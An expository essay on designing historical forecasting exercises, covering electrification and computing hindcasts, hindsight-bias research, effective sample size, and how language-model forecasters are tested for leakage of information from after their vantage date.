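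She beats both baselines comfortably, but partly because 90% is far too confident for such crude methods. At 70% and 30%, the baselines would score 0.29 and 0.34. Hindcasts on many technologies could supply better probabilities by showing how often such projections are wrong.

The form of the trend matters even more. Multiplying the motor share by the same factor each decade gives 85% for 1909 and more than 100% soon after. This absurd projection gets questions 1 and 5 right, and at 90% confidence it improves the trend baseline's score from 0.51 to 0.31. An organiser who chose the formula after seeing the answers could therefore make the forecaster look impressive or ordinary. Yes-or-no questions also give full credit to a projection of 85% when the true figure was 25%. Asking for a range as well would expose the size of the error.

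The straight line projected productivity closely for twenty years, giving an index of 165.6 for 1909 and 185.0 for 1919, when the actual figures were 166.5 and 186.6. For 1929 it projected 204.4, but the actual figure was 321.5. Productivity had stayed near its old trend over the first two decades even though the motor share had completely left its own. A forecaster who checked her method against those twenty years of productivity data would have been most confident in it just before the decade in which it failed.

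### A second exercise, on computing

For computing, a suitable vantage date is 31 December 1966. Computers were then large machines that specialists looked after in air-conditioned rooms, and the microprocessor was about four years away. The organiser can keep the same steps, starting with a packet of trade journals and company reports. Possible questions include these:

- Will total factor productivity in the United States grow by at least 1% a year on average between 1966 and 1989?
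- Will computers provide at least 5% of the services that businesses get from all their durable equipment in 1979? In 1990?
- In 1990, will most computers in offices be machines built for a single task?

The productivity question clearly resolves no. Growth stayed close to 1.4% a year from 1890 to 1966, then averaged 0.04% until 1989. Extending the earlier trend would have produced a large error, as in the electrification exercise, but in the opposite direction. This slowdown led the economist Robert Solow to remark in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The computer share rose from 0.56% in 1979 to 13.8% by 1990. The last question also resolves no, because general-purpose personal computers largely displaced word processors and other single-task machines during the 1980s.

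Faster improvement makes long-range errors larger. Suppose the price of a technology falls by 7% a year and a forecaster expects 5%. After twenty years, her projected price is about one and a half times the true one. If the price falls by 28% a year and she expects 20%, the same proportional error, her projection is about eight times too high. An exercise on computing should therefore score numerical forecasts using ratios or logarithms, so that one very large error does not determine the whole score.

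How much faster computers improved than electric power depends on the measure. David cites Daniel Sichel's estimate that the real price of computer services fell by 7.9% a year between 1987 and 1993, close to the 7.0% trend for electric power between 1899 and 1948. Jack Triplett objected that the price of a given amount of computing power was falling much faster. David replied that processor speed was a poor measure of useful work, because larger operating systems absorbed much of the extra speed and many features in other software went unused.

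Both measures are reasonable, but they measure different things, and a question written in 1966 about "the cost of computing" could easily resolve either way depending on which one was used. An organiser could ask about the cost of a fixed number of arithmetic operations, which is easy to define but becomes less relevant each decade to what people do with computers. The cost of a complete task, such as producing a business letter, stays more relevant, but the work involved changes. By the 1990s, producing a letter might involve style sheets, file servers and backup copies.

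The computer share has a similar problem. Statisticians adjust it for quality, so a faster computer counts for more, while the electrification figures just add up horsepower. David therefore compared computers with the motors that drove tools on the factory floor. Their share of factory horsepower grew by 26.2% a year from 1899 to 1914, against 26.4% for the computer share from 1979 to 1997. But the computer estimates stopped in 1992, and David extrapolated the rest. Over the thirteen measured years, the computer share grew by about 31% a year. David warned that close numerical resemblances between the two transitions were probably coincidences and could not be used to predict what would come next.

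The hardest questions to write are about uses that nobody had named at the time. An engineer in 1900 could have discussed putting a motor on every machine, because people had been arguing about it since 1895, but nobody in 1966 could have asked about desktop publishing. The microprocessor came out of an attempt to build a more flexible pocket calculator, and later turned up in cars and greeting cards. If the organiser asks a forecaster in 1966 whether most office workers will have a personal computer by 1995, the forecaster learns from the question that the possibility is worth considering. Leaving these uses out avoids the hint but also removes much of what made computing important.

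A partial solution is to ask the forecaster to list the main uses of computers she expects in 1990, with a share for each, and to reserve a share for "something not on this list". Judges would have to decide whether desktop publishing was a new use or a form of printing, and they should agree on a rule before reading the lists. The answers would be less exact than a horsepower count, but they would test whether a forecaster leaves enough room for surprises, which the electrification questions hardly do.

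### How much evidence one transition provides

The answers to the eight electrification questions depend on a few common facts, so the questions are not eight separate tests of skill. The illustrative forecaster lost most on questions 6 and 8, both times because she expected the productivity gains too early. Someone generally enthusiastic about electricity would have done well on questions 1, 4 and 5, perhaps without knowing anything about factories. Adding questions about street lighting or the sales of motor manufacturers would mostly reward the same enthusiasm.

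Statisticians measure the loss with the effective sample size, the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise average. Suppose there are *k* transitions with *m* questions on each, for a total of *n* = *km* questions. Assume that every question's score has the same variance, σ², that any two scores on the same transition have correlation *r*, and that scores on different transitions are uncorrelated.

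The variance of the total score on one transition has two parts. The *m* individual variances contribute *m*σ². There are also *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of questions, and each contributes *r*σ². The total is

*m*σ² + *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² = *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Adding up *k* independent transitions multiplies this by *k*, and turning the sum into an average divides the variance by *n*². Since *km* = *n*, the variance of the average score is

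σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*] / *n*

With independent questions it would have been σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives

effective sample size = *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

With 100 questions on 10 transitions, *m* is 10. If *r* is 0.3, the effective sample size is 100/3.7, or about 27. The electrification exercise alone, with eight questions and the same correlation, has an effective sample size of about two and a half.

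Writing more questions on the same transitions soon adds little. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches a limit of *k*/*r*, so even a thousand questions on ten transitions with a correlation of 0.3 would be worth only about 33 independent questions. One question on each of a hundred unrelated transitions would be worth 100.

This makes it much harder to tell skill from luck. Suppose a forecaster beats the baseline by an average of 0.06 per question on the 100 questions, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.25 across questions. If the questions were independent, the standard error of the average would be 0.025, and someone with no real advantage would do this well less than 1% of the time. With an effective sample of 27, the standard error is 0.048, and luck alone would produce such a result about 11% of the time. Among twenty participants with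 no advantage, about two would be expected to do this well. To match the precision of 100 independent questions, the organiser would need 370 questions on 37 transitions.

The value of 0.3 is an assumption. An organiser can estimate *r* from the scores, but ten transitions are too few for a reliable estimate. The correlation also depends on how the organiser writes the questions. A forecaster who expects the benefits of electricity too early loses points on question 6 but may gain some on question 1. Mixing questions in this way keeps most of the score from depending on one general attitude.

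Different transitions may not be independent. Ford's assembly line and the electric motor spread through American factories in the same decade, and each made the other more useful. An organiser who counted them as two independent transitions would overestimate how much the exercise could show about a forecaster's skill.

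## How people's knowledge of the outcome gets in

A forecaster asked to forecast as if it were 1900 can avoid looking up the 1919 figure, but she still knows that electricity won, and so does whoever compiled her documents. Experiments on hindsight bias suggest that people are bad at setting aside what they know about an outcome and seldom notice when they fail. She may therefore wrongly believe that she is judging the evidence as an engineer in 1900 would have.

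### Fischhoff's experiments

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on real events. The passages covered the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, a near-riot in Atlanta in 1967, and two psychotherapy patients. Students gave a probability to each of four possible outcomes, adding up to 100%. For the war, the outcomes included a British victory and a stalemate without a peace settlement. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence presenting one of the outcomes as what had really happened, and for three of those groups the sentence was false.

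The extra sentence reporting an outcome raised the average probability given to that outcome in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In one version of the Gurkha test, students who read only the passage put the probability of a British victory at 33.8%, while those who also read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. False reports also raised the estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38.4%, compared with 21.3% for those who read only the passage.

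The reports also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". On a seven-point scale of relevance, one set of students rated this fact 4.28 when they were given no outcome, 5.78 when they believed the British had won, and 4.11 when they believed the Gurkhas had.

None of this has to be a mistake, because an outcome is evidence about how likely it was. Suppose an urn holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and the first four draws give two of each. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, the chance that the next ball is blue is 50%. If it does turn out blue, the estimate for later draws should rise to 57%. It would be a mistake, though, to believe that one had said 57% before that draw.

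Fischhoff therefore ran two more experiments with the same passages. In one, he told students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. In the other, he asked them to guess the answers of students elsewhere who had not known it.

| Task for students who had read an outcome | Average rise in its probability (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Estimate the probabilities | 10.8 |
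| Answer as if you did not know | 9.2 |
| Guess the answers of students who did not know | 8.7 |

Telling people to ignore the outcome made so little difference that chance could explain it. A forecaster who sincerely tries to think like someone in 1900 is attempting the second and third tasks.

Fischhoff reports in a footnote that, in five other experiments, setting the possible outcomes in the past instead of the future had no effect on how likely people thought they were. This suggests that an organiser can tell participants an event is over without distorting their estimates, as long as the participants don't know how it ended.

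### Misremembering one's own forecasts

People also misremember forecasts they actually made. In *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974), Israeli students estimated the chances of fifteen possible results of President Nixon's 1972 trip to China, such as his meeting Mao at least once, and fifteen of his trip to the Soviet Union. Between two weeks and several months after the trips, they unexpectedly had to recall or reconstruct their estimates.

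About three quarters of participants generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they believed had happened. The proportion was 67% when they recalled their forecasts after two weeks and 84% after three months or more. For events they believed had not happened, only 57% generally remembered giving lower probabilities than they had, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

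As a result, the students' remembered predictions contained almost no surprises. Of the events they had originally given no chance, the students said 10% had happened, as had 16% of those they had put at 5%. Going by the probabilities they remembered giving, almost none of the events they had rated below 30% had happened.

### How large the bias is

Later studies have mostly confirmed the bias but suggest it is modest. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it likely. They called this small and estimated that the bias would change the decisions of between 0% and 27% of people, depending on the task and the type of outcome. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average difference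 of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are close, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.39 means a typical person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of those who don't.

Attempts to repeat the original work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a 2021 success with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, but also failures in 2024 and 2025. The 2021 team also repeated a related experiment on how people judge scientific findings, and FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists an effect of 0.40 for it. Two failures are weak evidence against the combined studies, but they are a reason not to treat 10.8 points as a fixed value.

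*Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* (Salmen, Ermark and Fiedler, 2022) provides the strongest evidence that people can set an outcome aside. Its 90 participants judged scenarios with two possible outcomes, such as whether a chemical would strengthen or weaken a hurricane. Those who saw the actual outcome gave it an average probability of 59%, compared with 50% among those who did not, even though all of them had been told about hindsight bias and instructed to resist it. When the same participants then saw the same scenario without the sentence that revealed the outcome, their average fell to 49%. Salmen and colleagues think people use an outcome partly because they assume that an experimenter who displays it wants them to.

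This helps organisers, who can at least leave the outcome out of the written materials. But the participants only had to disregard a fact they had learned minutes earlier about an unfamiliar scenario. The forecaster in the factory exercise has known about electricity since childhood and has never had a view of factory power that left it out.

### Four routes into a forecast

Most obviously, a trainee may remember the outcome. If she recalls the exact figure, she can say so. More often she has only a vague idea, such as that factories were electric by the 1920s, and may not count this as knowledge. Even a guess may bias her prediction. Two studies in the dissertation *I knew it all along* found that people with only a plausible assumption about what had happened showed about as much bias as people who knew.

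She may also use concepts that nobody had at the vantage date. When she reads the 1895 remark that power savings were trivial beside the motor's other advantages, she may picture an assembly line and so give the remark more weight than most engineers did at the time. Mukharji and Zeckhauser (2019), in *Bound to Happen*, distinguish uncertainty, in which people know what might happen but not how likely it is, from ignorance, in which they have not thought of the possibility. Knowing about the assembly line removes some of the ignorance that made forecasting hard in 1900. Unlike the S-shaped adoption curve, the assembly line is part of the answer to this exercise, and she will have no equivalent when she forecasts AI.

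The evidence packet is a third route, and it can mislead even a reader who has never heard of the technology. Going by Fischhoff's relevance ratings, someone who believes the British won will tend to include the officers' new caution in the packet, while someone who believes they lost may leave it out. Texts written after an event are riskier still. *Debiasing media articles*, by Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer, starts from the finding that Wikipedia articles can contain hindsight bias and pass it on to readers. Participants' recollections are also an unreliable guide to what mattered. Robert Kennedy's memoir of the Cuban Missile Crisis exaggerated his role and misrepresented his position. A prominent historian repeated that version in 1978, and only the release of White House tapes years later corrected it.

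Finally, knowledge of the outcome can get in through an explanation that makes the result look inevitable. Mukharji and Zeckhauser use the term "explanation bias" for the tendency to be too sure of why something happened. It differs from hindsight bias, which concerns whether one could have seen it coming. They suspect that historians are prone to explanation bias partly because a clear causal story wins more praise than a list of possible causes with a probability for each. Readers are in a worse position because they usually know less than the historian and mainly see the evidence that supports the story.

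Their own evidence is a rough count of articles in three American newspapers around the 2016 presidential election. Articles mentioning working-class men, a group thought to favour Donald Trump, rose from 97 in the month before the vote to 182 in the month after. Those mentioning suburban women, thought to favour Hillary Clinton, fell from 87 to 50. Some of this change was reasonable, because exit polls and turnout figures had given reporters new information. The researchers also didn't read the articles to see which ones offered explanations. But such a close election hardly justified so large a change in which voters seemed important.

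An exercise on electrification can easily introduce the same bias when the organiser explains the answers. If the organiser says that productivity could not rise until factories were rebuilt around the motor, a trainee may find this satisfying and conclude that any technology of this kind takes four decades to raise productivity. She would then give less attention to other possible causes, such as the end of mass immigration.

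### Inflated scores and false lessons

Leakage raises a forecaster's scores above what her judgment alone would produce, and it leads her to think big changes were easier to foresee than they were.

Even a modest bias can improve scores a lot. The illustrative forecaster in the electrification exercise had an average Brier score of 0.19. If some knowledge of the answers had moved each of her eight forecasts 10.8 points towards the truth, with none going below 0%, she would have scored 0.12. That improvement of nearly 0.08 per question is larger than the 0.06 advantage used earlier to show how hard it is to tell skill from luck. If every participant had the same leakage, the organiser might still rank them correctly, but would overestimate how far they beat the straight line.

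For someone practising alone, the false lesson matters more than the score. Suppose she would have given an event 30% without outside knowledge, but a half-memory takes her to 50%. When she finds out that the event happened, she concludes that her judgment was reasonable, when she should have learned that events of this kind often surprise her. Fischhoff and Beyth describe a similar case, in which a forecaster says 30% and later remembers saying 50%. He resolves to be better prepared for events that look 50% likely, which leaves him unprepared for the next one that looks 30% likely. A forecaster who applied this lesson to AI would be too confident that she will recognise the important developments early.

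Even if trainees don't know the outcome when they make a forecast, they can still learn the false lesson, because they may misremember the forecast once they see the answer. Writing it down prevents that but may not be enough. Many psychologists now divide hindsight bias into three parts that can occur separately. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* describes them as distorted memory of one's judgment, a feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, and a feeling that one knew it all along. A trainee can read her written forecast of 30% and still feel that the outcome was inevitable and that she had merely been careless.

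### What organisers can do

Asking people to be careful is easy, but *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) concludes that such warnings have no discernible effect. Other measures are meant to keep the forecaster from knowing the outcome, or to limit the effect on her forecast if she does.

**Skipping known cases.** A skip button like the one on Pastcasting lets forecasters avoid questions whose outcomes they realize they know. It doesn't help with vague memories, and everyone would have to skip a question about whether electricity succeeded. Skipping may also distort the sample. If people remember dramatic changes best, they will practice mostly on undramatic ones and learn to expect too little change.

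An organiser could disguise a case by replacing "electric motor" with "device A", removing the country, and expressing the figures as an index. This might work for a minor industrial process, but a device that replaces a central engine, runs from a wire and lets every machine have its own drive is easy to recognise. The studies of guessing suggest that merely suspecting the answer affects a reader's estimates. A wrong guess could do harm too, since the false outcomes Fischhoff gave people also moved their estimates. The disguise also removes information a real forecaster would use, such as the country's coal prices. Nobody seems to have tested how well disguised technology cases work.

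Obscurity is probably the best protection against forecasters remembering the outcome, and Fischhoff relied on it. Choosing an unfamiliar country helps only partly. A forecaster who knows nothing about its factories still knows that electric motors eventually replaced steam there, though she would have to estimate when. She is less likely to know what happened to an obscure technology, but the organiser still has to choose documents without favouring those that point to the actual result.

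Questions about amounts and dates are harder to answer from general knowledge, because few people remember, for example, that motors provided 25% of American factory power in 1909. Including questions on which general knowledge misleads also helps. Suppose the illustrative forecaster knows only that electricity won, and this moves each of her answers 10.8 points in electricity's favour. Her answer on the motor share improves, but she does worse on three questions where progress was slower than an enthusiast would expect, and her score improves only from 0.19 to 0.17. The drawback of numerical questions arises once trainees have seen the answers. Both meta-analyses found larger hindsight effects for almanac questions, which ask for facts of the kind found in reference books, so trainees who practise on figures especially need a written record of their forecasts.

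To consider the opposite outcome, a forecaster explains how things could have turned out differently before settling on a number. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes research in which imagining any alternative helped about as much as imagining the opposite, but finds little evidence that the technique improves doctors' reasoning. Guilbault and colleagues found that hindsight bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it, whatever method they used. Where the technique does help, it may be because people just split the difference between the alternatives, or feel less certain and move toward the middle, a possibility discussed in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* If a forecaster would have said 20% without knowing the outcome but says 65% knowing it, moving to 50% makes her look less biased without restoring her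 original view.

The technique makes more sense when the forecaster doesn't know the answer. Gill and colleagues recommend that historians use a version called dialectical bootstrapping, in which they make a prediction and then work out why it might be wrong, using different assumptions or data.

**Reconstructing the past situation.** The fifty-year review suggests that helping people recover an earlier perspective might work better than warning them about hindsight bias. Mukharji and Zeckhauser favour role-playing exercises. In one, students act as British merchant bankers who hold options on American railway shares, which will lose value if there is a war. The options expire on 12 April 1861. The students read newspapers and other material from the period, then decide whether to buy. Mukharji and Zeckhauser say the students come away with a better sense of how hard the Civil War was to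 predict, though this is a teacher's impression rather than a measurement. The exercise may still weaken the false lesson that the war was easy to predict, but the students' decisions could not fairly test foresight because they already know the war began on the day the options expire.

The organiser can check what participants already knew by asking which technology they think it was, what they believe happened, and where they learned it. Fischhoff and Beyth asked their students what they believed had happened on Nixon's trips, and were glad they had, because the students often disagreed with one another and with the press. They asked this last because asking earlier might have drawn attention to the outcomes and strengthened the bias. In a forecasting exercise, the organiser has to ask after collecting the forecasts but before revealing the answers, or people will report having known things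 they have only just read.

The organiser can compare the scores of participants who recognised the case with the scores of those who didn't. A large gap suggests that knowledge of the outcome affected the forecasts, although people who recognise old technologies may also know more about technology in general. This check only detects knowledge that people realise they have. It can't detect the effect of a later concept or a slanted packet, because both may affect every participant equally.

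### The best-documented cases are the best known

Fischhoff wanted events that students knew enough about to judge sensibly but whose outcomes they didn't know. He could find them because each event needed only a 150-word description. A technology exercise needs decades of consistent statistics, a clear definition for every question, and a packet of arguments from the time. Scholars are most likely to have assembled this material for technologies that became important, such as electrification, but people usually know how those turned out, which makes the exercise hard to do blind.

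The conflict gets worse as the exercise grows. By the earlier calculation, a precise test could require 37 transitions, and there may not be that many that are well documented but unknown to most participants. An organiser could assemble new data series from the archives of small industries, but each might take months, and records of failed technologies are likely to be sparse.

Questions based on unpublished documents, as in the tournaments that Gill and colleagues propose, partly avoid this problem. A participant may know all about electrification and still have no idea how much one Massachusetts mill spent on motors in 1908. Participants can't answer such a question from memory, but it tests knowledge of mills more than the ability to foresee a transition.

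How little participants should know about the outcome depends on the purpose of the exercise. A trainee can get useful practice from a famous case by writing down her reasons, giving ranges for the figures, and rereading her notes after she sees the answers. An organiser who wants to measure how well people foresee technological change needs cases whose outcomes the participants don't know, even if the records are worse. People can't forget the outcomes they already know, such as the spread of electricity, but researchers can train a language model only on text written before a chosen date.

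## Language models as blind forecasters

Because language models learn from text, researchers can hide later events from them in two ways. Some ask an existing model about events more recent than its training text and let it search only an archive of older web pages. This works only for the last few months or years, because existing models are trained on so much recent text. Others train a new model entirely on old documents, which can hide most of the twentieth century from it. Such a model has much less text to learn from and is far less capable than existing models.

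### Telling a model to ignore what it knows

A modern model would be easier to use, but it may use information from after the vantage date even when told to ignore it. Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, gave a model transcripts of company earnings calls from September to November 2019 and asked what risks each firm would face in 2020. The term "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although nobody had coined it when the calls took place. They also had a model pick the winners of very close US House elections from the candidates' biographies. It was right 70–80% of the time, although the results of such elections are supposed to be close to random.

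Explicitly telling a model not to use later information did not eliminate the leakage. Fischhoff's students had similar trouble when he told them to ignore an outcome. Disguising the case didn't reliably work either. After Sarkar and Vafa removed the company's name from parts of the transcripts, a model still named the right company 70% of the time. A language model would probably recognize an electric motor labeled "device A" even more often than a person would.

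### Bench to the Future

The forecasting company FutureSearch therefore restricts what its agents can read. Its benchmark, Bench to the Future, pairs resolved questions with web pages that the company saved before the answers were known. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz et al., 2026) describes the second version, which has 1,417 questions and an archive of 15 million documents. FutureSearch wrote the questions in October 2025, and they resolved by the end of December. For each question, it saved about 10,000 pages. An agent searches these pages, reads the ones it selects, and gives a probability with its reasons.

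The archive keeps later text out of the search results but can't remove it from the model, so Liptay and colleagues compared only models whose training text ended before October 2025. Forecasts by Claude Opus 4.7, whose training text ran to January 2026, appeared to draw on later knowledge. A fixed set of questions stops being a fair test as new models come out, so the company has to keep writing new questions.

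The benchmark measures accuracy with the Brier score. Because every agent searches the same archive, the benchmark can also help separate skill at finding evidence from skill at judging it. Liptay and colleagues ran four models as agents that did their own research, then gave the same models prepared research summaries and no way to search further.

| Model | Brier score, own research | Brier score, supplied research |
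|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.163 |

Opus was the most accurate when it could search for itself, but Gemini was better when both worked from the same summaries, so Opus's lead seems to have come from its research. Grok was the best calibrated of the four agents but the least accurate, because it gave similar probabilities to events that happened and events that didn't. In this it resembled Ann, the invented forecaster who gave every event a 50% chance.

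Liptay and colleagues also built a forecaster that scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus on the same 1,367 questions. Their methods included averaging several runs, forecasting related questions, and correcting for probabilities that had been too high or too low in the past. Averaging the four agents gave 0.125, less than half of that improvement. The improved forecaster's explanations also focused more on how the forecast might turn out wrong, which was among the three most prominent themes in 38% of them, compared with under 10% for Opus. But the designers had given those explanations a fixed structure, which may partly account for the difference.

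The researchers also used the improved forecaster to look for mistakes without relying on hindsight. A forecast of 20% can be excellent even if the event happens, so a bad score alone does not show bad reasoning. They gave human experts 130 of Opus's forecasts, including those that did worst relative to the improved forecaster, which hadn't known the outcomes either. The experts found serious errors of reasoning in only 24. In one case, Opus put the chance of a long strike by Nigerian university staff at 72%, largely because a union leader had said there would be no going back. The improved forecaster gave 30%, citing progress in negotiations, and no such strike took place.

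Another common error was relying on a past frequency after something had disrupted the process that produced it. The straight line through the factory productivity figures failed in the 1920s for a similar reason. However, these questions lasted less than three months and mostly concerned politics, markets, courts and diplomacy, with very little about how a technology spreads.

### Improving a forecaster on old questions

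The third version of the benchmark has 1,907 questions. The answer is a yes-or-no probability for 1,515 of them and a number for the other 392. FutureSearch uses the benchmark to develop its forecasting agent. Its engineers change the software or the instructions, run the new version on all the questions, and subtract the old version's score from the new one's on each question. This removes most of the noise from differences in question difficulty. A full run costs about $2,000 and takes hours, whereas a live tournament would take months to show whether a change had helped.

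This is closer to testing a method than to training a person. The language model doesn't learn from its mistakes between questions. The improvement comes from engineers keeping the changes that score well, and they can easily keep a useless one by luck. If they tried forty changes that had no effect, on average about one would look significantly better at the usual 95% level. The company acknowledges that a team can overfit a benchmark this way, so it relies on live tournaments, like the one its agent was leading, as the final test. That outside check matters a lot because the company built both the benchmark and the agent.

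In one experiment, FutureSearch ran Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort with two sets of software for searching and reading. The two versions did equally well on questions 30 days ahead, but at 60 days one version's Brier score had risen to 0.154 while the other's stayed near 0.144 (lower is better). If the ranking of two systems can change between one month and two, a good result at two months is weak evidence of which would better forecast twenty years of change in factory power.

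### Questions that give away their answers

A question can reveal its own answer even when the archive is perfect. Paleka, Goel and colleagues call this logical leakage in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They imagine a time traveller from 2035 who asks whether humans will find alien life before 2040 and promises to grade the reply. The answer must be yes, because nobody in 2035 could know yet that it was no.

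The same thing happens with ordinary questions. A reasonable question in 2021 was whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a forecaster who knows the question is being scored in 2025 can work out that she died. One benchmark used questions that had resolved by January 2024, including whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of its questions had resolved early and needed no forecasting. In another benchmark, at least 10% were trivial for the same reason.

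The remedy is to use only questions whose answers would be known by now, whichever way they turned out. The eight electrification questions qualify because their deadlines passed long ago. "Will fusion supply a tenth of the world's electricity before 2060?" would not qualify, because it could already have resolved yes but can't resolve no until 2060.

Questions written after the event can leak the answer more subtly. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could exploit shortcuts to correctly answer more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one set generated from news stories. News reports mostly cover things that happened, often in great detail, and the questions can reflect this. One asked whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Writing questions afterwards also tends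 to leave out some that would have been reasonable at the time. For example, a company that closes early in the year gets little coverage afterwards, so few people go back and write questions about its autumn revenue.

Technology exercises can have the same gap, since an organiser is unlikely to ask about devices that failed and were forgotten. The best protection is to draw the questions from a list made at the time, such as all the inventions in one year's volume of an engineering journal.

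Paleka and colleagues also warn that a forecaster can top a leaderboard by gambling. Suppose many questions about 2025 depend on an election that looks like a coin toss in 2023. A forecaster who answers 50% to all of them gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). One who picks a winner and answers 90% or 10% to match scores 0.01 if the pick is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, an average of 0.41. Gambling is worse on average, but if enough forecasters do it, one of them will probably finish first. The same strategy can work on questions about a single technology transition.

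### Search results from after the vantage date

The Pastcasting website checks dated copies of pages because people edit pages without changing their dates. Paleka and colleagues found several more ways for later information to get through. A page may carry an old article next to a recent comment or sidebar. Current search engines also rank old pages by what has since become important. When the researchers searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, pages about the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently. A search for "jan 6" limited to dates before 2020 returned pages about American electoral procedure.

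*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) estimates how much this affects forecasts. The researchers gave three models 827 questions that resolved after all the models' training text ended, so any leak had to come from the search results. They split each model's explanation into separate claims, checked when each claim could first have been known, and reran the model with different subsets of claims to measure how much each claim moved the forecast. With a date-limited search, claims from after the vantage date supplied 16.7% to 18.5% of the reasoning that drove the forecasts. That share fell to between 2.7% and 4.2% when a second process checked every claim and discarded the late ones. Without any search, it was below 1%.

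These figures suggest that a date filter on an ordinary search engine is a poor substitute for an archive saved in advance. They don't mean that a sixth of the forecasts were worthless, because a late claim doesn't necessarily reveal the answer.

### Why scores around a cutoff cannot isolate leakage

A model's training cutoff is the date at which its training text ends. Evaluators often compare its scores on questions that resolved before and after this date, and suspect leakage if it did better on the earlier ones. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) show that this comparison can't determine whether leakage occurred. A model can also legitimately do better on questions near its cutoff because its background knowledge is more current, an advantage they call recency.

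One study tested five leading models only on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so none of the answers could have been in the training text. When the questions were split into an earlier and a later half, four of the five models still did significantly better on the earlier half, with gaps of up to 0.061 on the Brier scale. An evaluator using the standard check would have wrongly concluded that all four had seen the answers. *Simulated Ignorance Fails (2026)* relies on a similar comparison. It tested whether nine models could ignore later knowledge on 470 Metaculus questions, assuming that a model that did so would perform equally well before and after its cutoff. The recency of the questions may explain some of any gap there too.

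The difficulty is easy to state in symbols. Let *m* be the model's measured Brier score on questions from before the cutoff, *m*₀ the score it would have earned honestly, and *L* the improvement due to leakage. Then

*m* = *m*₀ − *L*

The evaluator sees only *m*. If *m* is 0.15, the honest score may have been 0.15 with no leakage, or 0.25 with leakage of 0.10. Without further assumptions, *L* could be anything from 0 to 0.85, because the worst possible Brier score is 1. Adding questions makes the estimate of *m* more precise but doesn't narrow this range. For the same reason, equal scores before and after the cutoff don't show that a model is free of leakage.

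The evaluator therefore needs a reference from outside the test, and Zhang and Stadie offer two that can measure leakage.

If a model has not memorised the outcomes, its error should rise gradually as questions move further into the future. A sudden rise at its training cutoff is a sign of leakage, because the model can have memorised outcomes only up to that date. This test measures leakage only near the cutoff, and the evaluator has to know the date. Developers' stated dates are not always reliable. Paleka and colleagues told a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 that its knowledge ran to November, and it then gave the correct date of a mid-November meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. It may have guessed, since newspapers had discussed the meeting in October.

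The evaluator runs a **clean control model**, which cannot have read any of the answers but whose accuracy changes with time in the same way as the audited model's. If the audited model's Brier score is 0.05 worse on the later questions and the control's is 0.03 worse, the estimated leakage is the difference, 0.02. A control that is too weak gives a false alarm, because recency improves its accuracy only a little and so too little is subtracted. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the old GPT-3.5 Turbo as the control for a much newer model, the leakage estimate rose to 0.055.

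Among the leading models tested, only GPT-5.5 showed a clear sign of leakage, a jump of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The 95% interval runs from 0.057 to 0.124, and only 60 questions fell before that date. Five other models looked suspicious in the simple comparison but showed no significant leakage once matched with a control. However, those tests could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 0.05 to 0.10. The two best agents in the second version of Bench to the Future were only 0.012 apart, so leakage too small to detect could still change a ranking.

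### How much a partial memory is worth

Zhang and Stadie also worked out how far a partial memory improves a score. Let *h* be the honest forecast and *y* the outcome, 1 or 0. They assume that leaked information pulls the forecast some fraction of the way, *w*, from *h* towards *y*:

*p* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *wy*

Subtracting *y* from both sides gives the remaining error:

*p* − *y* = (1 − *w*)(*h* − *y*)

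Squaring this gives the Brier score, which is (1 − *w*)² times the honest one. The leak has therefore removed this fraction of the honest Brier error:

1 − (1 − *w*)² = *w*(2 − *w*)

The illustrative forecaster in the electrification exercise gave a 30% chance to the large rise in factory productivity in the 1920s, and scored 0.49 because the rise happened. Suppose a language model would also have given 30% without hindsight, but its training data included some later text about the period.

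| Strength of leak, *w* | Forecast | Brier score | Share of honest error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.49 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 37% | 0.40 | 19% |
| 0.3 | 51% | 0.24 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 0.1225 | 75% |
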